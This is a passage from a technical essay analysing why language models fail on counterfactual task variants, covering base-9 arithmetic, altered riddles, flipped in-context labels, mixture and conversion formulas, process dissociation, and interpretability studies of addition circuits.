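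If familiarity causes the errors, weakening the cues that make a picture familiar should reduce them. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. About half of the lost familiar answers became correct and the rest became other errors, as we would expect if the models were also poor at counting. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

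On part of the test, accuracy rose to about 40% as models wrote more before answering, then fell in the longest responses. The share of familiar answers fell throughout, so errors after long reasoning were increasingly of some other kind. Harder pictures may have led to longer responses, which would explain part of this pattern.

Counting legs on a strange dog uses the ordinary rule for counting, so it isn't a counterfactual condition in Wu and colleagues' sense. The study is strong evidence that a familiar answer can override a model's input, but it doesn't show that this happens in base-9 arithmetic.

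### Riddles with the trick removed

Altered riddles raise a similar problem in text. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 such pairs and gave each item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested the models without extended reasoning and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation.

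The nine models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but 50.7% of the altered ones. Every model did worse on the altered versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model gave a trick answer where a literal one would have worked. This measure is looser than counting default answers, because it would also count a new trick that the model invented instead of repeating the old one.

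The models used a trick on 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the altered ones, so the content of the question had some effect on their answers.

People showed the opposite pattern. A hundred adults solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered riddles weren't harder in themselves. The adults mostly preferred literal answers, which can also be a bias but helps when the trick is gone.

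To test whether memorization mattered, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. A model that had memorized a riddle better was more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) but less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

This reversal is better evidence for prior bias than the drop in accuracy. In the formula, memorization raises $b$, which increases $s + b$ and decreases $s - b$. If the models had a single procedure that was merely less practiced on the altered versions, more exposure to the originals should have helped with both or made no difference to the altered versions. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the most famous riddles may differ from the others in ways that also affect their altered versions.

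One could object that the models responded reasonably, because nearly every question that looks like a riddle has a trick, and a person who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have made a mistake. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the behavior may be statistically rational, but reply that the models failed to check whether the question needed a trick. In terms of Bayes' rule, a strong prior becomes an error when the text plainly rules out the familiar version, as "rode out on Monday" does.

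Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, can make the same kind of mistake. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a changed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the changed version, the best choice is to stay, but several models still recommended switching.

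The same study disguised other classic probability problems while keeping their structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and models not using chain of thought did worst. A pull toward a wrong answer can't explain this drop, because the original solution still worked. The disguise may have removed the help from familiarity, which would lower the log-odds from $s + b$ to $s$. It may also have made the problems harder to recognize or understand.

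*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used "unpuzzles", famous puzzles with a small edit that makes the answer obvious. The puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the original answer or used the original solution. This is a good way to collect examples of the failure, but the error rate on such a collection would overstate how often altered puzzles cause it.

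### Flipped labels

Giving a model misleading examples also sets evidence against a familiar answer. A prompt might show several film reviews with the labels reversed, so that glowing reviews are labelled "negative", and then ask for the label of a new review. Here $s$ is the evidence from the examples for the reversed labels, and $b$ is the bias against them from the usual meaning of the words.

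*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow reversed labels in the examples, while small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels. The researchers scored answers by the labels' ordinary meaning. When every example had a reversed label, a model that followed the examples perfectly would therefore score 0%, but the GPT-3 models tested fell only to about the level of guessing.

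In the formula, a score of 50% means that $s$ and $b$ are equal, but a model that answered at random would get the same score. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. We can't tell from these scores whether the two pulls were nearly balanced or the models were guessing.

The effect of model size varies across studies. Larger models were better at overriding the usual labels, but in tests of two families of open vision models, Vo and colleagues found that the larger models gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Earlier work on inverse scaling also found that larger models relied more on text they had learned. A larger model may be better at using the prompt and also know familiar facts better. Its accuracy depends on $s - b$, which can rise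 or fall with size.

The strength of the bias depends on later training as well as on how often each answer occurred in the original training text. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) notes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, had made models worse at following reversed labels. Symbol tuning trains a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that it has to learn their meaning from the prompt. This partly restored the ability, although the training included no reversed labels.

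### Misreading the rule or choosing the wrong answer

A model that gives the default answer may have picked it over a better one, or it may have replaced the changed rule with the usual one at the start and then applied that rule correctly. Both kinds of bias lead to the same errors, so counting default answers can't distinguish them.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case that looks like misreading, where bias toward the familiar puzzle changed a model's interpretation of the problem before it began to solve it. The classic Fibonacci puzzle asks how many rabbits will descend from one breeding pair. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as too trivial, interpreted the infertility as temporary, and gave the usual growing sequence.

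In arithmetic, the comprehension checks limit how much misreading can explain. Suppose GPT-4 ignored base 9 on a share $r$ of all questions and otherwise added as well as in base 10. Its accuracy would be $(1 - r) \times 98.2\%$, so its actual score of 38.6% would require $r$ to be about 0.61. Only half of the check items depend on the base, so with that $r$ it should have passed about 70% of them. It passed 90%, which implies that $r$ was 0.2 and that its accuracy on the sums should have been about 79%.

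Most of the lost accuracy must therefore have another cause. GPT-4 may have interpreted the rule correctly but then failed to apply it consistently during the longer task.

In the spatial task, GPT-4 also repeated the changed directions correctly for every rotated room, but it misplaced objects in most of those replies. Similarly, some drawings had a rotated line but an upright house.

With pictures, the evidence is mixed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the number of legs from the output of the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. It was 95% accurate. The encoders' output therefore contained the number of legs, so the errors must have arisen later. But a classifier trained for this one purpose may find information that the rest of the model can't easily use.

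Telling the models to rely only on the picture or to check their answers made little difference. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) found that directing two open models to a particular part of the picture could remove the bias. This suggests that the models can sometimes count correctly when directed to the right part, and that familiarity affects what information they extract from the picture as well as which answer they favor.

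Most long sums have no familiar answer, so any pull toward their base-10 results must come from familiar steps. "7 + 2 = 9" may have appeared many times in a model's training data, and this could make the model write 9 in a column of a base-9 sum where it should write 0 and carry 1.

This kind of bias would make each column less reliable, as unpracticed carrying would under partial abstraction, but it would also produce particular mistakes. In 27 + 62, a model might handle the right column correctly in base 9, carry 1, and then write the left column's total of nine as the familiar digit 9. Its answer would be 90, instead of the correct 100 or the default 89. A count of default answers would not include such errors, so finding them would require checking the released addition responses column by column.

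## A default-only route alongside a general one

Partial abstraction and prior bias both assume that a model uses the same procedure in base 9 and base 10. A large network could instead contain one method of adding that applies to any base but often fails, and another that is reliable but works only in base 10. Either method could then produce the right answer to a base-10 sum, but only the general method could do so in base 9.

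### The mixture formula

Suppose the general route gives the right answer with probability $g$ under either rule. When it fails, the default-only route gives the right answer with probability $m$, but only in the default condition. Then

$$C = g, \qquad D = g + (1 - g)\,m.$$

If $g$ is 0.4 and $m$ is 0.9, $C$ is 40% and $D$ is 94%. This mixture of two routes reproduces all three regularities. $D$ exceeds $C$ whenever $m$ is above zero, and $C$ is above zero whenever $g$ is. The second equation is equivalent to $D = m + (1 - m)\,g$, so $D$ rises with $C$ along a line of slope $1 - m$. When $m$ is 0.9, a 10-point rise in $C$ raises $D$ by only 1 point.

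Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{D - C}{1 - C},$$

the share of the general route's failures that the default-only route makes good. Any pair of scores with $D$ at least as high as $C$ gives a value between 0 and 1, so a single pair can't test the formula. It does fail when $C$ is higher than $D$, as it was for PaLM-2 in rooms with north and south swapped, because $m$ would have to be negative.

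The table gives $m$ for GPT-4's longer sums, with $C$ taken from each of the four counterfactual bases in turn.

| Digits | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With base 9, $m$ is 0.81 for both three and four digits. Between those lengths $C$ fell by 17.6 points, so $D$ should have fallen by about 3.3 points. It actually fell by 3.7. The mixture, like the column model, can therefore explain the slow decline in base 10.

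The base affects $g$ much more than $m$, which changes little. On two-digit sums, $g$ would be 0.39 in base 9 and 0.74 in base 16. GPT-4 may also have specialized routes for the more common bases, 8 and 16, but its scores in the rare bases, 9 and 11, still differ by 18 points. The general route must therefore be more reliable in some bases than in others, which is again partial abstraction.

If the general route is also more reliable in base 10 than in base 9, these values of $m$ are too high. If $g$ were 0.9 in base 10, $m$ would be 0.82 for two-digit sums, and if $g$ were 0.982, $m$ would be zero, so accuracy alone can't show that a second route exists.

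### Process dissociation in memory research

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to separate deliberate recollection from automatic familiarity. In 1991, Larry Jacoby introduced the process-dissociation procedure, which compares a test where the two work together with a test where they conflict.

In a typical version, people study a list of words and later see the first few letters of each. In the inclusion test, they complete the letters with a studied word if they can. In the exclusion test, they must use a word that was not on the list. A studied word that comes to mind automatically helps in the first test and causes an error in the second, unless the person also recollects studying it. If $R$ is the probability of recollection and $A$ the probability that the word comes to mind automatically, the share of studied words that people write is

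$$I = R + (1 - R)\,A, \qquad E = (1 - R)\,A$$

in the inclusion and exclusion tests. Subtracting gives $R = I - E$, and then $A = E/(1 - R)$. If people write 60% of the studied words in the inclusion test and 40% in the exclusion test, $R$ is 0.2 and $A$ is 0.5.

The inclusion equation has the same form as the equation for $D$, with $R$ in place of $g$ and $A$ in place of $m$. The counterfactual condition resembles the exclusion test because a familiar answer is an error in both. But Jacoby's estimates use the number of familiar errors, while the mixture uses only the number of correct answers.

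Counting the wrong answers that would be correct under the default rule would test a stricter version of the mixture, in which the default-only route keeps working under the changed rule and supplies its usual answer whenever the general route fails. Those default answers should then make up $(1 - g)\,m$ of all counterfactual answers, which equals $D - C$. For GPT-4's two-digit sums in base 9, the predicted share is 60% of all answers and 97% of the wrong ones.

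The stricter version fails in the spatial task. For rooms rotated by 180 degrees, $D - C$ is 89 points, but GPT-4 could have given the ordinary layout in at most 50 of the 100 rooms. If GPT-4 has a default-only route for this task, the route must often be inactive, or only partly active, when the directions change.

Jacoby's equations also assume that recollection and automatic memory are independent. Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, reported that this assumption fails. They argued that some words are easier for both processes, which causes the procedure to underestimate the automatic one. The error could be large enough to make the processes appear to differ when they don't.

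Jacoby, Toth and Begg (1997) replied with *In defense of functional independence*. Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, then set out when researchers can rely on the procedure, and found that it separated the two processes under conditions that encouraged people to retrieve words directly. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* identified another weakness in the procedure, which was that its estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the test and whether people's attention was divided, although an automatic influence should not depend on either.

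The independence problem also affects addition, because some sums are probably easier for both routes. Suppose the general route solves 60% of easy sums and 20% of hard ones, while the default-only route solves 95% and 65%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the default-only route solves 80% of it. If the routes are independent within each group, $D$ is 85% and $C$ is 40%. The formula then gives an $m$ of 0.75, below the true value of 0.80.

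Even without independence, the scores limit what share of the base-10 sums the default-only route can solve. If the general route is equally reliable in both bases, this share is at least $D - C$, because the general route solves only $C$ of the sums, and at most $D$. For four-digit sums, the share is between 69% and 83%.

### Stored answers and specialized procedures

A default-only route could be a set of stored answers or a specialized procedure that works on new sums but relies on something that holds only in base 10. Neither helps in base 9, so we can't distinguish them by comparing $D$ and $C$.

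The length of the sums can test whether GPT-4 relied on stored answers. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible sums by a hundred, so if GPT-4 relied on them, $m$ should have fallen sharply as the sums got longer. But $m$ stayed at 0.81 from three digits to four.

The lower limit of 69% would require stored answers to about 56 million of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, or 28 million if the answer to $a + b$ is also used for $b + a$. A specialized base-10 procedure is much more plausible than this much memorization.

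Stored answers may still help with short sums. If the procedure succeeds 81% of the time at every length, stored answers to about 85% of two-digit sums would raise $m$ to 0.97. But the procedure might instead make fewer mistakes on short sums. Stored answers and the procedure also overlap, because a procedure can use stored answers in its steps. Most people, for example, add long numbers using memorized one-digit sums.

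Chain-of-thought prompting provides indirect evidence of stored answers. PaLM-2's accuracy on base-10 sums fell from 98.7% to 82.2% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorized answers without learning how to derive them, so it makes more errors when it has to write out the steps. They also suggest that the request makes a model treat an easy task as a hard one.

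GPT-4 shows a similar loss on the ukulele task, along with a gain in the altered tunings. With chain of thought, its average $g$ over those tunings rises from 0.02 to 0.10, while $m$ falls from 0.39 to 0.11.

Jacoby's procedure is designed to detect this kind of result, in which one change to the task moves the two estimates in opposite directions. The result would make sense if GPT-4 had stored common fingerings from chord charts, which nearly always assume the standard tuning, and used them less when it worked through the notes. If GPT-4 had used a single procedure that became more or less reliable, both accuracies would have moved in the same direction. A weaker bias toward familiar fingerings, as in the evidence-plus-bias model, would also fit the result.

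### Parallel pathways for addition

Several explanations fit the scores, so some researchers have examined what happens inside the network. Language models are usually transformers, which divide text into tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and process them in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Researchers can alter the activity of particular parts and see whether the answer changes.

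In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, units that often respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. In a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study how Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

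Haiku used two pathways at the same time to add 36 and 59. In one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

These pathways are better described as two halves of one procedure than as the two routes of the mixture. Either route of the mixture can produce the whole answer, but Haiku needed both pathways for a single sum. The last-digit half is specific to base 10. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 4 in base 10, but in 5 in base 9.

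To test whether the last-digit features affected the answer, Lindsey and colleagues used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The same feature was active when completing the text required the end time of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. A base-10 procedure can therefore be general in the sense that it works across many kinds of text, but still be of no direct use in another base.

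Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for how much of Haiku's addition these pathways explain. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Haiku also gave its answer immediately, whereas GPT-4 wrote out intermediate steps for the longer sums. Each written step involves its own computation, so GPT-4 may have used a different method. A model's description of its method isn't a reliable guide either. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

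Another example is closer to a mixture of a default-only route and a general one. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", using both a pathway from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the two-step pathway was strong enough to determine the answer. A general method and a shortcut can therefore coexist in one model, though this example involves no changed rule.

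### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons in four open models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems such as "226 – 68 =" as prompts, and kept only those that the model answered correctly.

To find the parts of the network that mattered, they first ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads and most MLP layers had a large effect. They then kept these parts and set everything else to its average activity. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the remaining circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, as measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

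About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep performance high. Most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of all numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. No single neuron identified the answer, but many of them together raised the score of the correct one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic.

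They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. The loss was partial because several other heuristics still supported each answer. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer that were relevant to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

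Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no such method. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic, and the final set of heuristics emerged gradually.

They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. This fits a specialized procedure better than stored answers. It also complicates the mixture explanation, because some base-10 heuristics could still give correct answers in another base.

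In base 10, an even last digit plus an odd one always gives an odd last digit. This rule also holds in bases 8 and 16, because carrying there subtracts an even number from the column total. In bases 9 and 11 it fails whenever the right column carries. In base 9, for example, 7 + 2 gives a last digit of 0. If GPT-4 used such heuristics, they would have helped it more in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. It did score higher on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, so familiarity may not be the only reason for those scores.

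Heuristics learned for base 10 would then contribute somewhat to $C$, and $g$ would overstate how often a general route succeeds. A collection of narrow rules could partly transfer even if the model has no general route.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock. Heuristics could be what such a method looks like in single neurons, but Nikankin and colleagues argue that repeating features of this kind are only part of the mechanism.

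### Tracing both versions of a task

Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Nikankin and colleagues traced both the default and counterfactual versions of the same task. Their circuits show how models answer in base 10, but not whether the same parts are active, inactive or overridden in base 9.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it compares ordinary addition with addition that wraps around. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B added six and eight to get 14, then mapped 14 to February. It did not count directly around a circle of twelve months, although it represents the months in a circle. The features it used for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as base-10 addition requires, and not every 12.

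This suggests that a base-10 procedure need not be a default-only route. If a model can add in base 10 and then translate the result, that procedure contributes to $C$ as well as $D$, and the mixture would wrongly count its successes as the general route's. Researchers have also traced a circuit for off-by-one addition, in which every answer must be one more than the usual sum. That work, too, is mainly evidence about conversion.

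### Recalled facts against the prompt

Changed facts are easier to trace than changed rules. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small and the much larger Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this with "Apple", the answer it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt.

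GPT-2 scored the word in the prompt above the factual one in 96% of cases, and Pythia did so in about 70%. Ortu and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the scores of the two words. In GPT-2, two heads accounted for most of the effect favoring the factual word. They did this mainly by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its score, and they hardly raised the score of "Apple".

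To test the role of these heads, the researchers increased each head's attention to the word in the prompt fivefold. In GPT-2, this changed only two of the 33,264 attention values but raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three values in Pythia raised the share from 30% to 50%. Switching off the two GPT-2 heads cut factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

One network can therefore contain two sources of answers, and a few attention values can determine which answer it gives. But in these language models the fact and the prompt affected the same choice at the same time, whereas in the mixture the default-only route matters only when the general route fails. The result is closer to the evidence-plus-bias model. Repeating a word from the prompt is also far simpler than applying a new rule for carrying.

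A replication supports the main findings but narrows them. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the stated condition that the model had learned the fact. After rebuilding the prompt sets, they reproduced the results for both models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialized. One head strongly favored the word in the prompt, while support for the fact was spread over several heads.

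When Dotsinski and colleagues also tried replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the score of the word given in the prompt dropped markedly. Part of its earlier score must therefore have come from the models' tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way, whether or not they treated the first sentence as a redefinition. Changing the attention values also didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original prompts. More than half of those prompts concerned vehicles or computers and electronics.

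### Knights and Knaves

Researchers can watch memorization develop by training a model on a new task. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which. If Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so her statement is false and Ben must be a knight.

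The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 200 puzzles with two characters and 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters from three to eight. They trained some models on only the answers and others on the reasoning as well. They then altered the training puzzles, for example by replacing one character's statement so that the solution changed but the difficulty stayed about the same.

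Their memorization score combines accuracy on the original puzzles, $\text{Acc}$, with a consistency ratio, $\text{CR}$, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}).$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after the alteration, $\text{CR}$ is 0.6 and the score is 0.36.

A positive score doesn't by itself prove memorization. A model that solved every puzzle, original or altered, with the same independent probability $p$ would score $p(1 - p)$, which is at most 0.25. But scores on the training puzzles with eight characters were around 0.5, too high for such a model. Scores were also generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones.

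As training went on, the memorization score and accuracy on new puzzles both rose. Meanwhile, the model failed altered versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved. The score can rise while this share falls because the score is the share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles. If that accuracy rises from 30% to 90% while the share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.45.

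The models did learn something beyond the answers to particular puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of characters usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After GPT-4o mini was trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. There are about $10^{24}$ possible puzzles of this size, so the new ones are very unlikely to have been in the training set.

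Llama 3 improved even when every training answer gave at least one character the wrong role, perhaps because some of the other roles were still right. GPT-4o mini improved when no more than half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after an alteration. For Llama 3 on three-character puzzles, a classifier that used the text of the puzzle and the response ranked a puzzle the model still solved above one it no longer solved 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the model's internal activity, this rose to 70%. If Llama 3 has separate routes for memorized and reasoned answers, these signals are only weak evidence of which one it uses.

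One of the alterations, which is close to a counterfactual condition, reversed the definitions so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth, without changing the logic of the puzzle. This swaps "knight" and "knave" throughout the correct answer, so a model that repeated its training answer would get every character wrong. Accuracy was close to zero, and Llama 3's memorization score under this change was about 0.8. But the models had been trained on puzzles in which knights always told the truth, which did little to teach them to use the definition in the prompt, so the result may not apply to models without that training.

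In the mixture, accuracy near zero under the reversed definitions means that $g$ was near zero. The trained models nevertheless solved many new puzzles under the ordinary definitions, so they must have had a default-only route besides stored answers. They had probably learned a solving procedure that depended on knights telling the truth.

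## Solving the default version first and converting the result

A mechanism specialized for base 10 can still help in base 9 if the model also converts between the two bases. The model then uses its mechanisms in sequence, rather than in parallel as in the mixture.

To add 27 and 62 in base 9 this way, a model first converts both numbers to base 10. Two nines plus seven is 25, and six nines plus two is 56. It then adds these in base 10, without having to carry at nine, and gets 81. That is nine nines, which is written as 100 in base 9.

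It could also start from the default answer, 89, and correct it. A carry in base $b$ takes $b$ from one column and puts 1 in the next, where ordinary notation counts it as 10. Each carry therefore raises the written number by $10 - b$ in its own column. If $K$ is the set of columns that carry in base $b$, numbered from 0 at the right, then

$$\text{result in base } b = \text{result in base 10} + (10 - b)\sum_{i \in K} 10^i.$$

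In base 9, both columns of 27 + 62 carry, so converting the base-10 sum, 89, means adding 1 for the right column and 10 for the left, which gives 100. In base 11, only the right column of 25 + 68 carries, so converting the base-10 sum, 93, means subtracting 1, which gives 92.

### The product formula

Suppose a model solves the default version with probability $D$ and converts correctly with probability $t$, independently of the first step. A wrong default result will normally lead to a wrong final answer, so

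$$C = D \times t.$$

If $D$ is 0.9 and $t$ is 0.6, $C$ is 0.54. Although the model has no procedure that works directly under the changed rule, the formula reproduces all three regularities: $C$ is below $D$ whenever $t$ is less than 1, is above zero whenever some conversions succeed, and rises in proportion to $D$.

For GPT-4's sums in base 9, $C/D$ gives a $t$ of 0.39 with two digits, 0.37 with three and 0.18 with four. A fixed $t$ fits the first two lengths but not the last, though $t$ should fall with length because longer numbers take more steps to convert. If each digit multiplies $t$ by the same factor, that factor is 0.63, 0.72 or 0.65 when estimated from two, three or four digits. These values vary about as much as the reliabilities per column under partial abstraction, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4 added in base 9 or converted.

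In base 16, $t$ falls from 0.75 with two digits to 0.11 with four. Conversion could partly explain this steep fall. A four-digit number in base 16 can be as large as 65,535 in base 10, so a model that converts would often have to add longer base-10 numbers than the ones used to measure $D$.

GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 than in base 10 after seeing 16 worked examples. Conversion is a less likely cause of this remaining gap, because GPT-4 would have had to ignore the column method shown in the examples.

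### Failing the same items

The formula makes a stricter prediction for individual items. If a model solves the default version of item $i$ with probability $d_i$ and converts the result with probability $t_i$, then

$$c_i = d_i \, t_i \le d_i.$$

A model that only converts default answers should therefore fail every counterfactual item whose default version it always fails. The link between failures would be weaker if the two versions were merely similar in difficulty. In the earlier example of a test with easy and hard halves, the model solved 17% of the counterfactual items whose default versions it had failed.

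To run this test, a researcher has to pair each item with the right default version. The fourth note of "Twinkle Twinkle" in A flat major pairs with the fourth note in C major. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the right default version depends on the model's method. If the model corrects the default answer, it is 27 + 62 in base 10. If the model converts the numbers first, it is 25 + 56. In that case, comparing 27 + 62 in the two bases could show no link between failures, even if the model converted every time. The test also needs several attempts at each item, because a model may recall a note correctly on one attempt and not on another.

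PaLM-2's results on the spatial task contradict the formula even without paired items. With chain of thought, the model scored 84% in the default layout and 95% with north and south swapped, which would require a $t$ of 1.13. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not noise.

PaLM-2 might still have been converting from the swapped layout, which Wu and colleagues note is the convention in several plotting libraries. If it knew that layout better, it could have solved the room task there first and converted the result to the researchers' default with a $t$ of 0.88. But this makes the explanation hard to refute, because $C$ can never be higher than $D$ if we choose the starting layout after seeing the scores. We would need separate evidence of which layout PaLM-2 knew best.

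### Melodies, altered premises and rotated drawings

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models could have used conversion in three of their tasks. Conversion would make the counterfactual version of the melody task harder, so $C$ would understate a model's ability. It would offer a shortcut in the logic and drawing tasks, so $C$ would overstate the model's ability there.

A model could store a tune as steps of a scale. The fourth note of "Twinkle Twinkle" is the fifth step, which is G in C major and E flat in A flat major. With the tune stored this way, every key should be about equally easy. A model could instead store the notes of the C major version and shift them when the question names another key, as musicians often do. The counterfactual task then requires recalling the C major note, which is the whole default task, and also shifting it.

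GPT-4's scores fit the second method somewhat better. It named the right step of the scale in 94.3% of the comprehension checks for unfamiliar keys. If it had stored the tunes as steps, its accuracy in those keys should have been about 94% of its C major accuracy of 64.3%, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was 44.9%, which implies a $t$ of 0.70. A tendency to give the familiar notes of the C major version could also explain the loss.

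The scores for each position in the tune don't rule out conversion, but they don't support it much either. The formula requires that $C$ not exceed $D$, and this holds at all seven positions. But $t$ would have to be 0.93 for the fifth note and 0.52 for the sixth, and shifting a sixth note shouldn't be much harder than shifting a fifth. These values of $t$ are rough, though, because they come from only eight tunes.

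For the logic task, Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has memorized a problem with nine premises about dogs, along with its answer. If the counterfactual version replaces "dogs" with "headphones", the model could change every "headphones" back to "dogs" and give the memorized answer. It wouldn't need to convert the answer, because renaming the objects doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows.

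GPT-4 could gain from solving the default version first and converting the result even if it had never seen the problem, because common sense was enough to answer the default items. Wu and colleagues found no good way to forbid this shortcut and suggest it may be one reason scores on the altered premises were generally high.

The prompt for the drawing task banned `rotate`, `scale` and any transformation function that the model might define itself, to prevent conversion. Otherwise, a program could draw an ordinary house and then call a function to rotate the picture. A model could still convert by arithmetic. On a canvas of height $H$, it could turn a picture upside down by replacing each vertical coordinate $y$ with $H - y$.

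Converting a finished drawing would keep all its parts, but some of GPT-4's rotated objects were cruder, which suggests that it didn't always convert one. It may have drawn these objects from scratch, or left out details to have fewer coordinates to convert.

Wu and colleagues contrast these superficial changes with number bases and list indexing, which they think require a model to understand the changed rule. This is convincing for indexing, because subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets would not always turn ThonPy into correct Python. ThonPy looks up dictionary entries by their keys, as Python does, and negative positions keep their ordinary meaning. The model has to know what kind of object each variable holds before it can translate the program.

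The case is weaker for number bases. Converting 27 in base 9 to 25 in base 10 requires knowing what the base-9 columns mean, but after that the model can do all the adding in base 10.

### Overfitting or competent problem solving

Conversion adds a step, which can lower a model's score even if the model understands the task. But Wu and colleagues say that relying on conversion may itself be a sign of overfitting. Their prompts didn't ask for any particular strategy, and a model could have mapped the abstract tune directly onto the new key. If it went through C major every time, what it had learned was tied to that key.

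A critic could reply that reducing a new problem to a solved one is ordinary good practice. Computers routinely convert decimal numbers to binary, add them and convert the result back, and that doesn't mean they can't add. A model that could convert reliably between any two bases would have $t = 1$ and no gap. On this view, a low $C$ shows that the model is poor at converting, but is little evidence of how well it understands addition.

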